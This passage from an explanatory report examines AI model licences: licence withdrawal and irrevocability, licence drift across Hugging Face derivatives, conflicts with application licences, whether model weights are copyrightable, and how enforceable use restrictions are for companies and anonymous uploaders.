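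The Creative Commons licences explicitly cover withdrawal. Under section 6 of BY-NC 4.0, the owner may stop distributing a work at any time, but this doesn't end the licence. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is also irrevocable, so Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 didn't make the mirrors illegal. Under that licence, users should make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model, but they don't have to stop using the model if the developer withdraws it. The MIT licence doesn't include the word "irrevocable", which leaves slightly more room to argue that it can be revoked, although programmers have treated it as permanent for decades.

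A developer can still choose a stricter licence for later versions. In 2023, HashiCorp did this with Terraform, a tool for managing servers. Other developers took the last version released under the old licence and continued it as OpenTofu. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 140 companies backed OpenTofu within six weeks.

A user can lose permission by breaking the terms, whether or not the original is still online. If the GPL covered Heron-Clinic and the hospital released it under closed terms, the hospital would lose its rights under the GPL. It could regain them by correcting the breach, and a first-time offender has 30 days to do so after the owner complains. People who had received Heron from the hospital would keep their own rights as long as they followed the GPL. In 2023 a court in Milan took a stricter view of a permissive software licence.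 According to Jewitt and colleagues, it ruled that breaking the conditions removed the licence retroactively, so a company's earlier sales became infringement.

Leaked copies never had a licence. The person who leaked Meta's first LLaMA model, for example, couldn't pass on rights they didn't have, and Meta's public licence for Llama 2 didn't cover the leaked model.

Adding a licence label to a leaked copy doesn't make it legal. For example, people shared Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, under an MIT licence label, but a Danish rights group still forced its withdrawal in 2023.

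A model's licence affects how an uploader can respond to a takedown notice. If Microsoft sent a copyright notice about a mirror of WizardLM 2 that complied with the Apache 2.0 licence, the uploader could send a counter-notice citing that licence. Someone who uploaded the leaked LLaMA weights would have no licence to cite, though they could argue that Meta has no copyright in the weights.

### How often does the declared licence change?

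Laufer and colleagues compared the declared licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links on Hugging Face. In 14.98% of the links, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent, a change called licence drift.

The researchers then looked for the order of licences that best matched the direction of the changes. The best order starts with Gemma and Llama 3.1 and ends with several Creative Commons licences and the GPL. It fits 84% of the changes, compared with about half for a random order. Laufer and colleagues conclude that licences generally change from restrictive and commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones. For instance, Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's ban on sexually explicit content.

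The 84% would count a change from MIT to the GPL, which adds conditions, because MIT comes before the GPL in this order. It therefore can't be read as the share of changes that loosened the terms. A change from MIT to the GPL is also legal if the developer keeps the original notice. Laufer and colleagues say in a later abstract that the changes often violate the parent's terms, but we can't work out how many do from that abstract or from the 14.98%.

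Some licence changes are probably mistakes. Software writes many derivatives' model cards and may fill in a default licence. Uploaders may also pick a familiar licence from the menu without reading the parent's terms. Sometimes only the tag changes, for example when the parent's developer chose "other" and the derivative's uploader entered the same licence by name. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but carelessness could produce much the same pattern.

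A new licence label can't give users more rights than the uploader had. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a count by the software analyst firm RedMonk, notes that some models have an Apache label although their developers trained them using Llama, whose licence doesn't allow this. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* cites MixLoRA, a fine-tune of Llama 2 labelled Apache 2.0. Someone who downloads a model like this in good faith may break Meta's terms without knowing they exist. In US copyright law, an honest mistake isn't a defence, though it can reduce the damages a person owes.

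Wrong licence tags also accumulate. If the chance of a change were 15% in every generation, 44% of five-step chains would keep the original tag throughout (0.85⁵). A developer at the end of a chain would have to check the page of every ancestor model, and some of those pages may be gone.

In *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) examined copyleft violations in a dataset of about 15,000 models. They describe three problems with model licensing: developers use licences that don't suit models, violations spread to further derivatives, and the licences of combined models conflict. They argue that these problems are hard to fix because developers often don't know everything their model depends on.

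### Are use restrictions becoming more common?

Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues labelled by hand, the share of downloads under licences with acceptable-use policies, which ban particular uses, fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024 and stayed at 9.7% in 2025. Open-use licences had about 54% of downloads in 2023 and 55% in 2025. For recent years, these figures don't support the paper's claim that open-use licences are in decline and are being replaced mainly by licences with acceptable-use policies.

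A clearer trend is the growing share of downloads that go to models with no documented licence, which rose from 17.3% in the period up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025. Obscure models lack licences more often. RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that almost 70% had no licence. Among the licensed models, Apache 2.0 was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and OpenRAIL came third.

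By default, other people may not copy a work that has no licence. But if a redistributor forgets to state the licence on a quantized copy of an Apache-licensed model, the original developer's permission still applies, though it is harder for users to discover.

### Do the terms reach applications?

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that load popular models and compared each program's licence with the model's. They found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and programs, or 35.5%. Their software could resolve 86% of the conflicts by suggesting a different licence for the program.

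The result depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. When the researchers used the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI licences, the figure was 3.2%. With the rules from an earlier study, it was 1.1%. Most of the difference comes from the 109,214 conflicts that involve a model with an AI-specific licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, in a program with a permissive one. Without these cases, the rate would be about 5%.

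Many of the conflicts that Jewitt and colleagues call violations probably aren't. Programs of this kind often download the model from Hugging Face instead of including a copy, so the user gets the weights under whatever licence the model has there. An MIT label on the program covers the programmer's own code and doesn't obviously change the model's terms. A company that checks only the program's licence can still wrongly assume that it covers everything the program uses.

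The same team's *Don't Trust the Label* follows 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Developers kept an AI-specific licence in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and a copyleft licence in 39.0%. The 2025 study had lower figures, 0.4% and 25.3%, but used a different sample, so the increase doesn't show that developers have improved. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that bans certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped this type of licence.

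In one study, permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Most developers put a permissive licence on their own software anyway, so this figure doesn't show that they were careful with the licences they inherited. The study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

People often fail to meet even the few conditions in permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD didn't include the full licence text. Of the applications that used a model with both the full text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 well-known organisations had both the text and a notice.

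Jewitt and colleagues warn that without these documents, a user's permission may be in doubt. This seems too pessimistic when the owner applied the licence label. A laboratory that labels Heron "apache-2.0" has made its intention fairly clear, even if it forgot to attach the licence text. The omission matters more when somebody else redistributes Heron, because they must include the licence and notices but may not have them.

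### Can a developer enforce the terms?

Courts enforce software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the owner of an open-source program could enforce its licence conditions through copyright law. In 2024, a French appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL.

Model weights are a harder case because they may not have copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley argue that they probably don't in the United States, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, a rule that also makes Anthropic's copyright in Claude Code uncertain. People choose a model's training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Second, copyright doesn't protect a method of operation, and weights are largely instructions for turning an input into an output.

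The best counterargument is that copyright protects compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that someone who downloads a model copies all of it, whereas the courts that refused to protect functional parts of software mostly dealt with partial copying. However, a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, and nobody writes a model's weights. A developer would do better to point to its creative choices in selecting and arranging the training data, though Henderson and Lemley doubt that this is enough.

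If weights have no copyright, the GPL, Apache 2.0 and OpenRAIL lose most of their force, because users don't need permission to copy something that nobody owns. A developer also couldn't properly use a copyright notice to remove leaked weights, though it might still have a claim against the person who leaked them, for example for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Even if a developer has a copyright, it can't enforce every licence term with an infringement suit. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the copyright permission itself, and covenants, which are separate promises. The rule that the hospital must include the licence when it shares Heron-Clinic may well be a condition, because it governs copying. A ban on using Heron to harass people has much less to do with copying, so a court might treat it as a covenant, which the laboratory could enforce only under contract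 law.

A contract can sometimes restrict the use of material that has no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced the terms on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, although copyright didn't protect the listings. By the same reasoning, Meta could enforce its terms against someone who clicked to accept them before downloading Llama. Other US courts have been less willing to enforce contracts that create rights copyright law doesn't provide. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying song lyrics whose copyright Genius didn't own.

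The greater difficulty is that contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Someone who downloads Llama from a mirror may never have accepted Meta's terms. OpenRAIL licences are meant to solve this by requiring each person who shares the model to impose the same bans on the next, but if one uploader leaves them out, later users haven't agreed to them. Gating has the same weakness. The developer gets a record of who accepted the terms, which makes a claim against those people easier, but the record doesn't include anyone who downloads an ungated copy.

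Supporters of use restrictions can reply that developers have few other tools once the weights are public. Meta made a similar case to the US government in 2024, citing Llama 2's ban on certain high-risk uses as a way to reduce harm. The agency that received Meta's comments later listed government approval of model licences as one possible policy. A licence can also work without a lawsuit. For example, Hugging Face removed the Xi Jinping singing model partly because a licence banned political uses.

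California has made licences part of its AI regulation. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in their systems' output. These providers must also require licensees to keep the system's ability to add the markers, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. A provider probably could not meet these licensing requirements for a model it had released under Apache 2.0, because that licence is irrevocable and allows people to make such changes.

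When Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024, no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its model terms, although some had suspended accounts. They thought Stable Diffusion offered perfect test cases, since its terms prohibit harassment and people openly used it to make fake nudes. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but relied on California's unfair competition law, not the model licences. The main US copyright rulings on AI in 2025, in cases against Ross Intelligence, Meta and Anthropic, were about training data and didn't decide whether a developer can control what others do with its weights.

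Companies may also settle these disputes privately. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an article on a personal website, describes a controversy over the use of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The model's licence, a modified version of MIT, requires large commercial users to give credit. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership", so there was no ruling on whether Cursor had met the terms.

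Better licences could solve part of the problem. Duan and colleagues have drafted a set for models, with options for attribution, non-commercial use, copyleft and responsible use. The Linux Foundation also has a model licence, OpenMDW, now at version 1.1, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Clearer wording would help people who want to comply, but it can't create a copyright in the weights or bind someone who never agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley think legislators should decide which uses of AI to ban, instead of leaving it to companies' licences.

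### What do licences do for companies and anonymous uploaders?

A company that obeys licences can build a product on an Apache-licensed model and keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. It should save a copy of the licence and a record of where and when it got the weights, since the original page may be gone when someone asks. Llama's terms also allow commercial use, but Meta can end the permission after a breach, so the company has to keep track of the naming rule and the banned uses for as long as it sells the product.

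Companies also have more to lose from a dispute. In *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, a participant in the Open Source Initiative's review of Duan and colleagues' licences argued that only a few commercial users would be worth suing over copyleft. They concluded that a copyleft clause makes a model risky for businesses and probably makes no difference to anyone else.

An anonymous uploader has little reason to worry about a lawsuit. The developer would first have to find out who they are, then spend far more on lawyers than it could recover. The uploader's main risk is that the hub will remove the page for breaching the licence, but they can then open another account or use another site.

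Often the uploader hasn't broken the licence. If Heron has an Apache 2.0 licence, the hobbyist who removed its safety training and published Heron-Free only had to include the licence, keep the notices and mark the changed files. The laboratory could ask a hub to remove Heron-Free under the hub's own rules, but not for breaking the licence. Under OpenRAIL, the hobbyist would also have to pass on the list of banned uses. That list won't stop someone who wants to use Heron-Free for fraud, but its ban on medical advice may lead a hospital to choose a different model.
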